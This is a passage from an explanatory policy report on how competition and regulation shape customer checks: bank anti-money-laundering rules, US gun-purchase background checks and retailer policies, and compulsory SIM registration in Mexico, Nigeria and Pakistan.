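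After reviewing a sample of app-based and other new banks in 2021, the FCA concluded that the group as a whole needed to do more about financial crime. It praised some of the technology these banks used to verify customers quickly, and did not object to fast signup as such. Older banks had also had weak money laundering controls, and the FCA published notices against Standard Bank, Barclays and Deutsche Bank over them between 2014 and 2017. Neither the Monzo case nor the Starling case shows that an older bank loosened its checks to keep up with the new ones.

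### Do banks under pressure attract criminals?

A few British cases aren't enough to separate the effects of competition from those of careless growth, so it helps to compare many banks. *Dirty Money*, a study that Gao, Pacelli and colleagues circulated as a draft in 2022, does this using suspicious activity reports. American banks must send these reports to FinCEN when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes.

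Their theory starts with a bank that chooses how strict to be. The bank sometimes learns that a customer is laundering money, and sometimes learns nothing either way. A lax bank reports only the customers it knows to be launderers, while a strict bank also reports the unclear ones. The regulator investigates every report, and occasionally investigates a whole bank. If *s* is the chance that the bank recognises a launderer and *q* is the chance that the regulator investigates the bank, then a launderer at a lax bank gets caught with probability

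*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

With *s* at 50% and *q* at 10%, the result is 55%, compared with 100% at a strict bank. Launderers have some idea of which banks are lax, so they go to those.

A bank with lax identity checks gains customers whom stricter checks would keep out, but it risks a fine. For a bank with healthy profits from ordinary customers, the fine outweighs the gain. A bank with small profits has less to lose, because a fine can't take more than the bank has, so it may risk being lax. Competition reduces profits, so more competition should lead more banks to be lax. This resembles Thanassoulis's argument that thin margins shrink the penalty for misconduct, but here the bank's laxity also changes who its customers are.

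To test this, Gao and colleagues counted reports per person in each American county. They measured how concentrated local banking was by squaring each bank's share of deposits and adding up the results. Four equal banks give 0.25, for example, and a single bank gives 1. They then compared changes in each county with changes in other counties of the same state in the same year, allowing for income, house prices, crime and ethnic make-up. A rise of one standard deviation in concentration, roughly a typical difference between counties, went with 11% to 16% fewer reports. (That is the range in the draft's introduction. Its results section gives 16 to about 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.)

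Gao and colleagues argue that lax banks attract so many extra criminals that the total number of reports rises, even though these banks report a smaller share of their suspicious customers. The increase could instead mean that competition made banks more vigilant and better at catching criminals, but two findings offer some support for the first explanation. Banks were more likely to face a money laundering penalty later where report volumes had been higher, which would be surprising if the reports reflected good controls. The pattern also persisted after the researchers allowed for reports from casinos and money transfer businesses, so higher crime in competitive counties doesn't fully explain it.

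Gao and colleagues' best test used the shale boom, when new oil and gas drilling brought large deposits to banks with branches in the drilling areas. In counties in other states where the same banks had branches, reports fell by about 4% to 10% for each standard deviation of exposure to the boom. Drilling in one state has no obvious effect on money laundering in another, so the banks' improved finances are a plausible cause. But this only tests the effect of a bank getting richer. The finding on concentration is weaker because no comparable outside event changed the number of competitors.

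From these patterns, the researchers estimate that the laxest tenth of banks handle about 30% more criminal customers than the strictest tenth. They did not observe these criminals, so the estimate depends on their model being right about how launderers choose a bank.

Suspicious activity reports are also a poor measure of onboarding friction. Banks file them after an account is open, so the number of reports doesn't show how strict the identity checks were. Filing also involves a lot of judgement. In a survey of 17 large American banks that Gao and colleagues cite, the banks' systems raised 16 million alerts in 2017, which led to 640,000 reports, and only about 4% of those reports led to a response from law enforcement. Supervision could affect the numbers too. Ağca and colleagues point to a study by Gara, Manaresi, Marchetti and Marinucci (2024) of how inspections affect banks' reporting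 in Italy. If inspections make banks report more, a rise in reports may reflect fear of inspectors rather than a change in the banks' customers.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models the same incentive to relax checks as the two-provider example, except that customers leave to avoid delays, frozen accounts and a loss of privacy. The less vigilant rivals they join also benefit from the reduction in crime that stricter banks pay for. Each bank therefore spends less on detection than would be best for everyone. Monzo's advertising fits this model well, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

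### What tougher enforcement did

If competition weakens identity checks, tougher enforcement should strengthen them, and it can also change which banks are competing. Ağca and colleagues studied what happened after American regulators became much stricter about money laundering in 2012. That December, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, or 8.7% of its previous year's pre-tax profit. First Bank of Delaware had lost its charter over similar failures a month earlier. Large banks responded by hiring more compliance staff. By 2013, JPMorgan had added 4,000 and HSBC had added 3,000.

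Small banks couldn't absorb the cost as easily as large ones, because a compliance system is expensive even for a bank with few customers. One industry estimate put the cost of anti-money-laundering work at 0.83% of assets for small banks and 0.08% for large ones. Ağca and colleagues expected the burden to be heaviest in counties that the federal government had designated as centres of drug trafficking, where banks have more suspicious customers, and compared these counties with others between 2010 and 2016.

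After 2012, small banks cut back in the drug-trafficking counties relative to other counties, while large banks expanded. The total number of branches and the total amount of small-business lending did not change noticeably. Some local economic measures improved slightly, including the number of business establishments, which rose by about 1% relative to other counties. Enforcement therefore gave an advantage to banks that could spread the cost of checking over more customers, but it didn't leave these counties without banks. Like a small bank, an app-based newcomer starts with few customers to spread that cost over, so it has a strong reason to automate its checks or leave some out.

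It isn't clear that moving business to large banks improves the checks. Ağca and colleagues think that some of the small banks that cut back may have had weaker compliance systems, but they also raise the possibility that large banks are more willing to take on risky customers because they are "too big to jail". In the study by Gao and colleagues, low profits were linked to more suspicious activity mainly among the largest banks. HSBC, a large bank, paid the largest 2012 penalty that either study mentions.

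### Does KYC reduce crime?

Money laundering may amount to 2.7% of the world's GDP, according to a United Nations estimate cited in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (2025). Such estimates are far too rough to show whether changing signup rules affected money laundering, so researchers have to look for indirect signs.

Ağca and colleagues checked whether crime fell in the drug-trafficking counties after enforcement tightened. They found no noticeable change in FBI data on offences such as murder, robbery and theft. This is some evidence against a large effect on local crime, but weaker evidence about KYC as a whole, because the data leave out money laundering and drug money a bank turns away in one county may belong to people who commit their crimes in another.

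The European evidence is slightly more encouraging. *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* compares countries in the European Union. In its initial models, countries and years with more reports had more money laundering convictions later on, though twice as many reports went with less than twice as many convictions. But countries that file many reports may also have better police and faster courts. Convictions also don't measure prevention, because KYC checks that deterred all money laundering would leave nobody to convict.

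Both studies look at anti-money-laundering work as a whole, without isolating the identity check at account opening. Monzo's records are more specific. Of the 69,685 customers in the fraud database sample, Monzo had already removed 5,038 because they fell outside the risks it was willing to take, and a "significant percentage" of those 5,038 were in the database. Monzo accepted that checking at signup would have prevented those accounts. So a check can keep risky people out of one bank, though they may go to another. A shared database helps with this because every other member can see the applicant's record.

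KYC probably makes some crimes harder to commit and some criminals easier to find, but there is no good estimate of how much crime it prevents.

### New rules in 2026

Governments in both countries have been revising these duties, mostly to cut work they consider unproductive. Several of the American changes are still proposals, including an April 2026 plan by FinCEN and three banking regulators to rewrite the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Under the plan, regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking some kinds of enforcement action against a bank (FinCEN, *Key Changes Program NPRM*, 2026). They would also distinguish between a badly designed programme and a well-designed one that staff run badly (FinCEN, *Program NPRM FactSheet*, 2026). Monzo failed in both ways, since it had never planned to ask what accounts were for and later broke a ban it had agreed to follow.

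The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. The Fed would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This would lower the expected penalty for a bank that skips a minor step. It probably wouldn't have helped a bank like Monzo, whose weaknesses the FCA considered serious or systemic.

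On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed three changes to how banks identify the owners of business customers:

- Banks would not have to collect the same details again each time an existing customer opens another account. FinCEN had already granted this exemption, and the rule would make it permanent.
- Banks could ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
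- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number.

WilmerHale, a law firm that advises banks, says the exemption removes "a great deal of customer friction" that adds little value. This seems right as long as the owners haven't changed since the bank last asked. The ban on taxpayer numbers would add friction by making it harder for business owners without a Social Security number to open an account, whether or not they are dangerous. The ban follows from a May 2026 presidential order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026), in which President Trump also told regulators to consider stricter customer identification rules within 180 days. The public can comment on the November proposal until 19 January 2027.

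In August 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster. The government now depends more on what banks find out when those companies open accounts.

Britain changed its money laundering regulations on 9 June 2026, and most of the amendments took effect three weeks later, according to Regulation Tomorrow. They narrow the range of high-risk countries for which a bank must automatically carry out enhanced checks, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026 laid in Parliament* (2026). The Law Society's *Money Laundering Regulations review* describes them as targeted changes that partly address "unnecessary over-compliance". Competition for customers would by itself produce the opposite, but a bank that fears a fine more than it values a new customer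 may demand documents that the law doesn't require, or turn the customer away.

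## What happens to gun purchase checks when strictness is left to the seller?

American gun dealers must by law run a background check, but if the FBI hasn't finished it after three business days, they may either hand over the gun or keep waiting, a choice that banks mostly lack. Walmart has waited for a completed check since 2002 and says its gun sales did not suffer. Some other chains adopted the same rule, but at least two large ones refused.

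### Buying from a licensed dealer

Suppose a man tries to buy a hunting rifle on a Thursday. He gives his name and description on Form 4473 and states whether any legal bar on owning a gun applies to him. The dealer then contacts the FBI's background check system, NICS, by phone or online. The system searches three databases for criminal records, protection orders, warrants and similar information. In some states the dealer instead contacts a state agency, which searches the same databases.

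The dealer receives one of three answers: proceed, deny or delay. A delay often means a record is incomplete, so FBI staff have to ask courts or local agencies for the missing part. If three business days pass without an answer, federal law allows the dealer to complete the sale but doesn't require it, which is known as a default proceed. The day of the check and weekends don't count, so the man could collect his rifle the following Wednesday, according to *Delayed NICS Transfers & the Fallacy of the "Charleston Loophole"*, a fact sheet from the gun industry's trade body, NSSF. The FBI keeps looking for up to 88 days. If it then finds that he is barred from owning a gun and he already has the rifle, it asks the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to retrieve it.

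NICS processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024 (Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*). Many checks are for permits and other purposes. The industry's adjusted count, meant to reflect sales, was 14.6 million (The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for December, Q4 and Annual 2025* (2026)). The gun-control group Giffords reports that about 10% of checks need further review and about 4% take more than three business days. Citing the FBI's report for 2025, it puts federal denials at about 100,000. That year the FBI also referred to ATF at least 2,232 buyers who had obtained guns by default proceed and were later found to be prohibited from having them.

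Federal law lets a private seller who isn't in the business of dealing in guns sell a rifle to a stranger without a background check, though 22 states and the District of Columbia require checks for some or all private sales. In 28 states, a buyer can also show a dealer certain state permits instead of going through a new check. The state must have issued the permit within the past five years after its own check, but someone convicted of a violent crime in the permit's second year can keep using it if the state is slow to revoke it.

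### How dangerous are the delayed buyers?

Federal law barred Dylann Roof from buying a gun, but in 2015 a dealer was able to sell him a pistol because the FBI hadn't obtained his police record within three business days. In such a sale, called a default proceed, the dealer may go ahead without a finished check. About two months later, Roof used the pistol to kill nine worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

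Gun-control groups argue that delayed buyers are unusually risky. Giffords Law Center's *Fixing the Default Proceed Flaw* (2017) reports that default proceed sales are eight times as likely as other sales to involve a prohibited buyer. In the cases the FBI eventually resolved, nearly a quarter of the buyers were prohibited. Everytown's *Close the Charleston Loophole* gives a lower ratio, reporting that checks that take more than three business days are four times as likely to end in a denial.

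Gun-rights groups use different figures. In 2017, 310,232 checks were still open after three business days, and the FBI made 6,004 retrieval referrals. *Default Proceeds Replaced by Default Infringement* (2019), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), concludes that 98.1% of default proceeds involved buyers who were not prohibited. The NSSF divides referrals by all NICS checks, which gives 0.01% for 2019.

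The NRA got its 98.1% by counting every buyer as eligible unless the FBI made a referral. But the FBI can make a referral only after it has finished the check and the dealer has handed over the gun. Giffords says that in 2024 the FBI reported no final outcome for almost 71% of checks that took longer than three business days. If the same was true in 2017, only about 90,000 of that year's 310,232 such checks had a known outcome, and the 6,004 referrals were nearly 7% of those. The NSSF's 0.01% is even less informative about delayed buyers, because most of the checks included in it were never delayed and many were not for sales.

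According to the NSSF's fact sheet, 12% of delays that go beyond three business days eventually end in a denial. Out of 1,000 sales, about 40 would still be open after three business days, and about five of those buyers would turn out to be prohibited, assuming the FBI finishes all 40 checks. A dealer who waits would hold up about 35 lawful customers to stop those five. Both sides can be right, because most delayed buyers are allowed to own guns but are still much more likely than other buyers to be prohibited.

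How long the 35 have to wait matters too. Giffords reports that in 2,519 cases where a prohibited buyer got a gun by default proceed, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to decide. Some checks never finish. NRA-ILA's *Latest Anti-Gunner Demand* (2015) objects that if dealers always waited, a lawful buyer could lose the sale just because the FBI ran out of time. The NSSF says only 0.7% of delayed checks in 2019 were never resolved, which is hard to reconcile with the 71% that Giffords reports for 2024, even though the 71% covers only the longest delays. The difference between an unreported outcome and an unfinished check may explain part of the gap.

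*Why Anti-Gunners in Congress Want to Close a Non-Existent Loophole*, an article in the NRA's magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, also argues that the FBI would have no incentive to finish checks promptly without the three-day limit. This argument is stronger against a national law than against a single cautious dealer, since the limit would still apply to other dealers' sales.

### Walmart's decision to wait

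A Walmart memo told managers that from 29 May 2002 they needed a "proceed" from the background check before handing over any gun, "no matter how long it takes". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wal-Mart Tightens Gun Policy*, the group Americans for Gun Safety had written to several large retailers that April, asking them to adopt a "don't know, don't sell" policy. Walmart executives looked into the matter and were troubled by national data on how many prohibited people bought guns by default. Deseret News' *Wal-Mart toughens background check policy for gun sales* gives a slightly different but compatible reason, that the company's own research had found its guns being used in crimes.

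In 2001 police in Pleasanton, California, suspended a Walmart store's gun licence because the store had repeatedly let buyers collect guns before their checks were complete. A clear rule for every store may have been easier to enforce than a three-day count.

In 2008 Walmart and Mayors Against Illegal Guns agreed on a ten-point code that included the policy. NRA-ILA (2019) complained that the company still "won't use the safety valve", and as of March 2026 Walmart still said on its website that customers must pass the check.

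A Walmart spokesperson told The Trace (2015), a news site that began with funding from the gun-control group Everytown, that the company's measures hadn't hurt gun sales, but gave no figures. The claim is plausible because few customers are affected. Only about 40 of every 1,000 face any extra wait, compared with the 100 of every 1,000 applicants who disliked the check in the two-provider example. Some of those 40 should not get a gun anyway, and many of the rest may not mind waiting another week for a hunting rifle. The store also spends almost nothing on making customers wait.

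Walmart could also lose some gun buyers without much harm to its business. It called guns and ammunition an extremely small part of its total sales, and estimated its share of the American firearms market at about 2% (Walmart's response on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site). Newspapers in 2002 had called it the country's biggest gun seller, but nobody collected central sales data to support that ranking. If Walmart's share did fall, strict background checks may not have driven customers away, because it also stopped selling AR-15-style rifles in 2015 and raised its minimum age for gun buyers to 21 in 2018.

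When Walmart tightened its policies again in 2019, NRA-ILA's *NRA Statement on Walmart's Decision to Change Firearms Policy* (2019) predicted that Walmart's queues would move to other retailers. The prediction covered a package of changes, mostly to what Walmart sold, so it offers little evidence about waiting.

Other chains were split in 2015 over whether to follow Walmart's policy. Dick's Sporting Goods, Academy Sports and Big 5 confirmed that they did, according to the campaign group Moms Demand Action. The Trace also lists Sports Authority and Gander Mountain, though the NRA reported a month later that campaigners were still asking Gander Mountain to change. After the Charleston shooting, 13 senators asked several sellers to wait for completed checks (Office of Senator Reed's *Reed Aims for an End to 'Default' Gun Sales*). Cabela's and Bass Pro Shops refused. Much less is known about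 independent shops, but the California dealer Ron Godwin told The Trace that Walmart's policy had no real effect on small dealers.

### What happens when one dealer is stricter

A strict shop can lose a customer without preventing anyone from getting a gun. In 2023 Cecil Trimble, a restaurant manager in Florida, tried to buy a pistol from Bass Pro. Williams (2023) reports in *Bass Pro's background check policy raises questions* that the clerk told Trimble he had been approved, but that Bass Pro would not sell to anyone who shared an address with a person whose purchase had failed. Trimble's brother-in-law, whose driving licence still showed Trimble's address, had apparently answered a question on the form wrongly a month earlier. The rule seems designed to stop straw purchases, in which an eligible person buys a gun for someone who isn't.

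Trimble bought the same model from a local shop the next day. A real straw buyer could have done the same. This is only one customer's account, published by a gun-rights group, and Bass Pro didn't comment. But it matches the two-provider example, where checks by only one provider made the public no safer.

Milwaukee had a better result. In 1999, ATF identified the dealer Badger Guns and Ammo as the national leader in sales of guns that later turned up in crimes, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Great Gun Regulation Debate* (2013). In response, the store stopped selling the small, cheap handguns often called "Saturday night specials". Criminal use of recently sold handguns of this type then fell by 96% in Milwaukee. The number of crime guns recently sold by the store fell by 73%, and the flow of all new, trafficked guns to the city's criminals fell by 44%.

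Some buyers may have moved to other dealers, but apparently not all of them did, because then the citywide figure would hardly have changed. For a 73% fall at one store to produce a 44% fall across the city by itself, the store must have supplied at least 60% of the city's new crime guns beforehand. Other changes in Milwaukee could also explain part of the decline. The store removed a product, which differs from adding a check because a buyer who wants a cheap pistol can't get one there by waiting longer or showing better documents.

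The improvement didn't last. Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and colleagues examined guns that Milwaukee police recovered between 1996 and 2006, and Webster described a "large increase" in Badger's guns reaching criminals, according to ScienceBlog. In 2003, Congress restricted the release of the gun-tracing data that had brought the store bad publicity. If bad publicity had made the store careful, the restriction gave it less reason to stay careful. The store's owner surrendered his licence in 2006 after ATF took action.

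Legal pressure may work better. New York City sued 27 dealers in 2006, and 24 of them agreed to follow a code almost identical to Walmart's. The Trace cites a 2013 Johns Hopkins study that found an 84% reduction in the flow of crime guns from these dealers. The city had picked them because guns they sold were repeatedly used in crimes there, so some improvement might have happened anyway. The figure also covers only guns from those dealers, so it doesn't measure how many buyers went to other dealers instead.

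### Smith & Wesson's agreement

The gun maker Smith & Wesson shows how much a company can lose when its customers object to the principle of a safeguard. On 17 March 2000, after negotiations to settle lawsuits against it, the company signed an agreement with the Clinton administration. It had to fit locks to its guns and develop "smart guns" that only an authorised person could fire, according to the federal housing department, which helped to negotiate the agreement (HUD, 2000).

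Some terms added friction for buyers. Dealers could not sell a Smith & Wesson gun until the customer passed a background check, which ruled out default proceeds, sales that go ahead because the check wasn't finished in time. A customer buying several guns could take only one home immediately and had to wait two weeks for the rest. Dealers also had to secure their stock and train their staff every year, and they could sell at gun shows only if every seller there ran background checks. Smith & Wesson could stop supplying dealers who broke the rules.

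About 22,000 retailers stocked Smith & Wesson's products. Hausman describes an uproar among gun owners and the rest of the industry, and some vowed to boycott the company. Its sales fell by roughly half, according to a company spokesman quoted in Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001). Sturm, Ruger overtook it as the largest American handgun maker in summer 2000, and Smith & Wesson laid off about 125 workers that October. Its British owner, Tomkins, had bought it for $112.5 million in 1987 and sold it in May 2001 for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a start-up with five employees.

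The halved sales reflect at least three reactions. Some customers boycotted the brand on principle. Handloader's *Smith & Wesson* recalls that some dealers dropped it because they didn't want a manufacturer telling them how to run their shops. Even customers with no objection could then no longer find it there. Other people may have bought another brand to avoid the extra steps, as a strict company should expect.

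No available figures separate the three causes, but ordinary substitution was probably the smallest. Most buyers already had to pass a federal check, and most of those passed within minutes. The two-week rule affected only people buying more than one gun at a time. It's hard to see how these inconveniences could have driven away half of the company's customers, especially since the agreement's future was still unclear when Tomkins sold the company. Anger at a deal with an unpopular government and the dealers' refusal to stock the guns better explain the size of the loss.

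The sale price is also a poor measure of the boycott's effect. Saf-T-Hammer took on liability for the many lawsuits against Smith & Wesson, and an analyst told the Associated Press that the price reflected this. According to The Auto Channel (2001), Tomkins was leaving the business regardless of the boycott, because it was selling off a division to concentrate on engineering and Smith & Wesson was the last company in it.

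Walmart kept its policy when it faced talk of a boycott two years later. Its shoppers mostly came for things other than guns, whereas a gun maker that loses its gun customers has nothing else to sell them.

### When the law requires the wait

Several states decide for dealers how long a sale must wait for the background check. Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah make dealers wait until the check clears, California allows up to 30 days for it, and Delaware adopted a 25-day limit after the Charleston shooting. A cautious dealer in these states can't lose a sale to a less cautious one nearby, though buyers may still find a private seller or travel to another state. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2002 that illegal buyers were already bringing guns into California from neighbouring states with looser laws.

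Extra time helps background checks catch prohibited buyers. Since 2022, federal law has given the FBI up to ten business days to check a buyer under 21 if the first three days turn up a possibly disqualifying record. Giffords reports that these stricter checks had blocked nearly 900 prohibited buyers by September 2024. Extra time is particularly important in domestic violence cases, because an assault record often doesn't show whether the victim was a partner or relative. From 2006 to 2015, nearly a third of denials over misdemeanour convictions for domestic violence took more than three business days. Some of the people denied may have found guns elsewhere.

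Waiting periods work differently because they delay everyone, including buyers who have already passed the check. NSSF's *Waiting Periods* (2021) argues that they can't prevent crime because guns used in crimes were sold an average of 9.3 years earlier. But some of those guns could still have been used within days of being sold, and a three-day wait could affect those cases. The average also doesn't cover suicide, where an impulsive purchase may matter more. The better test is whether deaths change after a state introduces or repeals a waiting period.

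Permits to purchase move the check from the shop to a public office. Officials have up to 30 days to decide in New Jersey and up to 180 for handguns in New York, so a dealer can't win customers by offering a quicker decision. But a permit can remain valid after its holder becomes ineligible. To address this, the Illinois State Police continuously check permit holders against relevant databases.

Oversight of dealers may matter as much as rules for buyers. Gun trafficking within states was 64% lower in places with strong dealer regulation and oversight, according to a 2009 study by Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli that Everytown summarises in *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower*. Places with strong oversight probably differ in other ways, so regulation may not account for the whole difference.

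### Private sales and reluctant dealers

Laws that require checks on private sales usually need a licensed dealer to run them, and some dealers would rather not. Walmart voluntarily waited for its own customers' checks, but according to the NRA, it stopped selling guns in California, Delaware and New Mexico to avoid processing other people's sales. HeraldNet's *Walmart has complex history as gun seller* confirms that the company announced its withdrawal from New Mexico in July 2019, after the state began requiring checks on private sales.

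Open refusal has also weakened these laws. Medical Xpress (2018) describes research by Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues on Washington and Colorado. In Washington, gun groups and gun show organisers rallied people not to comply. In Colorado, some county law enforcement officials reportedly refused to enforce the law, and some retailers refused to process the checks. Private sellers are also harder to inspect than shops, because they have no licence to lose and may keep no records.

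### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Even licensed dealers rarely see an inspector. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 8,472 firearm compliance inspections and 127,739 licence holders, including nearly 50,000 collectors. Even if ATF had inspected only the non-collectors, it would reach each one about once every nine years on average. Inspectors recommended revoking the licence in 83 inspections, about 1% of the total, though another 881 ended with the licensee giving up the licence or going out of business.

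Inspectors found 14,776 cases in which a dealer hadn't recorded the details of a NICS check on the buyer's form, and 7,134 in which a dealer hadn't verified or recorded an identity document. A missing entry doesn't prove that the dealer skipped the check, but it makes it hard for an inspector to tell whether the check was done. None of these rules stops a dealer from using default proceed, which is legal.

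The risk of losing their licence may also lead dealers to take more precautions than the law requires. Williams suggested that Bass Pro's strict address rule was a response to a rise of more than 500% in licence revocations under President Biden. The Trump administration ended the "zero tolerance" inspection policy in 2025, which gives dealers less reason to add such precautions.

Some of the waiting periods are also being challenged in court. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sided with the NRA and others who are suing to end the state's three-day wait (Soule (2026), in *Florida's gun waiting period could end as state AG sides with challengers*). In September, the NRA and the Second Amendment Foundation urged the Supreme Court to review Maine's 72-hour wait (Edwards (2026), in *SAF and NRA Team Up to Urge SCOTUS to Accept Waiting Period Case*).

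The federal government added one optional check for dealers in 2026. Since 27 November, they have been able to run employees who handle guns through NICS (Parsons (2026), in *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*). Customers never see this check, so a shop that uses it doesn't risk losing them to a rival. A rule the administration proposed in the summer could affect competition more, because it would let sellers ship guns directly to buyers' homes (Miller (2026), in *Guns could be shipped directly to homes under major rule change*). A customer whose local shop insists on a completed check might then find it easier to order from a shop that doesn't.

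## Does compulsory SIM registration work when operators compete for subscribers?

SIM registration laws require the same check from every mobile operator, so in principle no operator loses customers by complying. But operators leave much of the checking to shops and street sellers who earn money by selling SIM cards, and the records are often unreliable. Pakistan got better records by matching buyers' fingerprints against a state database and cutting off cards that nobody re-registered. It's still unclear how much registration reduces crime, in Pakistan or anywhere else.

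### What registration requires

Without a registration law, customers on monthly contracts still have to identify themselves because the operator bills them, but prepaid customers can buy a SIM card with cash and stay anonymous. About 72% of the world's mobile subscriptions were prepaid in 2020, and about 94% of Africa's. *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021* (Yongo, 2021), a report for the operators' trade body, GSMA, counted 157 countries that required prepaid customers to register.

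Four-fifths of these countries require operators only to record the customer's details, typically with a copy of an identity document, and hand them over when the authorities ask. Another 7% make operators send records to the government routinely. The remaining 13% make operators check the details against a government database or something like a smartcard. About 8% of the governments require fingerprints, iris scans or other biometric data. That doesn't always make the check stronger, because an operator can collect a fingerprint without comparing it with anything.

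### Who does the checking

Operators register many customers through small independent resellers, and often pay them a commission for each SIM card they activate. Suppose a stallholder earns 50 cents a card, and a customer shows an identity document that doesn't look quite right. If the stallholder refuses it, they lose the 50 cents, and the customer can try the next stall. They will probably never hear about any fraud committed with the card if they accept it.

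The New York garages that tested car emissions faced a similar choice. Even a country with a single operator would have this problem, because its resellers would compete with one another. Rival operators probably make it worse. In many countries people keep SIM cards from several networks for their different offers and coverage, so they can easily add another. If an operator inspected its resellers closely, they might also promote a competitor's cards instead.

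The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the garages. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) warns of compliance failures "especially through independent channels", but it doesn't discuss commissions or compare resellers that face more and less competition. Honest resellers also make mistakes, and Australian law enforcement agencies have noted that people can get round identity checks fairly easily because shops struggle to validate documents.

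Registration databases are often full of unreliable information, Jane Duncan, a South African professor who studies surveillance, told The Citizen for *Crime*, an article on SIM registration in Tanzania. The article attributes this partly to governments leaving registration to vendors with little quality control. *Liberty vs Security* (Bell, 2020) reports that in 2016 a Singapore court gave a four-year prison sentence to a man who had supplied phone shops with over 66,000 illegal SIM cards, which helped loan sharks and drug dealers avoid detection.

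Many SIM cards registered in another person's name have nothing to do with fraud. In some countries, a man with identity papers registers a card for his wife, who has none, and becomes legally responsible for how she uses it. The GSMA surveyed 8,000 adults in Algeria, Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Pakistan, and 18% of SIM users had no card in their own name. Yongo's estimate that this amounts to about 285 million people is probably too high, because it seems to apply the adult rate to the whole population, including children. Even so, police in these countries would often find that a card is registered to someone other than its user.

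### Mexico's three attempts

Mexico's first SIM register took effect in April 2010. Many people lacked official papers, and operators had no good way to verify what customers told them. GSMA reports that the register increased phone theft, reportedly because criminals used stolen phones to avoid being traced. It also led to cases of identity theft. When the government ended the programme in 2012, it and the operators wrote off a significant investment.

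Mexico then replaced registration with a less visible control. Under a 2014 law, the authorities could get a court order to make an operator locate a suspect's phone. Civil society groups worried about how the authorities might use the location data.

A second register would have collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial images, but the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*. The government published rules for a third on 9 December 2025, according to the Suprema Corte's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2025), a digest of the official gazette. Since 9 January 2026, every line has had to be linked to a named person or company. El Cronista reports that the operators keep the data instead of the government, that a person can have up to ten lines, and that a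 line without a named holder can lose everything except access to emergency numbers.

A week before the original deadline of 30 June, more than 83 million lines were still unlinked (El Imparcial's *Mientras más de 83 millones de líneas siguen sin vincularse* (2026)). The regulator acknowledged that registration was behind schedule and announced an extension, according to Diario de Yucatán's *CRT anuncia prórroga para el registro de líneas telefónicas en México* (2026). It published amended rules on 30 June, as listed in the Suprema Corte's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2026). The new deadlines depended on the last digit of the phone number.

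This time the regulator enforced them. *Desactivan 4.9 millones de líneas de telefonía móvil en México* (Medina, 2026) reports that 4.9 million lines had been deactivated by August. El Imparcial's *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México al 5 de diciembre* (2026) reports that Mexicans had linked 107.8 million lines by 5 December, or 89.9% of the target. That percentage implies a target of about 120 million lines, after about 25 million disused ones were removed. Including them would lower the share to about 74%.

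More than 2.1 million lines ending in 7 faced suspension because their owners had missed the registration deadline, while owners of numbers ending in 8 had until 15 December and those ending in 9 until 31 December (unomásuno's *Más de 2 millones de líneas celulares terminadas en 7* (2026)).

Customers can't avoid the new rules by switching operators, since all operators face the same deadlines. The pressure to relax the rules came from the number of people who would have lost service at once. The number of linked lines doesn't show how many are registered under the right name.

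### Fingerprints in Nigeria and Pakistan

Nigeria tried to make registration work by punishing an operator. In October 2015 the telecoms regulator fined MTN, the country's largest mobile operator, 1.04 trillion naira (about $5.2 billion) for failing to cut off about 5.2 million improperly registered SIM cards in time. The fine came to 200,000 naira (about $1,000) a card, far more than a typical prepaid customer would have spent in a year. MTN settled for 330 billion naira in 2016, still more than 60,000 naira a card. President Buhari justified the pressure by saying that terrorists were using unregistered cards and that Boko Haram had killed at least 10,000 Nigerians since 2009.

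In the two-provider example, a penalty this large would keep both providers checking. But it can only make operators carry out the check that the rules describe, and Nigeria's check had a serious gap. Operators took a photograph and a fingerprint from each customer but, as of 2016, did not compare them with a national database. GSMA noted that professional criminals could therefore create false registrations, although the photograph and fingerprint would still link somebody to the card. By early 2021, the government was making operators re-register all SIM owners against their national identity numbers, so fining MTN had evidently not produced a register that satisfied the government.

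Pakistan connected the two databases sooner. It introduced paper registration in 2008, found it unreliable, and began requiring a fingerprint check for new cards in mid-2014. After a terrorist attack that December, it extended the check to nearly all of the 135 million cards already in use. The Pakistani Taliban had used a woman's SIM card in an attack on a school in Peshawar, according to a news headline that The Citizen cites.

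Under the new system, the customer gives a fingerprint and a national identity number at the shop, and the national database checks whether they match. The reseller still operates the scanner but no longer decides whether the identity is genuine, so a reseller who earns commission has less opportunity to be lenient. Customers re-registered 108 million cards, and the operators disconnected the other 27 million. Many of those probably belonged to people who had kept a different card, though some may have been the cards of poor people who couldn't register in time.

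Several conditions made this possible. A national identity database already covered about 90% of the population. All five operators had to meet the same deadline, and the government waived its usual fee for each lookup. Regulators also agreed that a verified SIM card would satisfy the KYC requirement for a mobile wallet, an account for sending and storing money by phone. Operators could therefore sell financial services to customers they had already checked. Nigeria, by contrast, prohibited its operators from using registration data for anything else.

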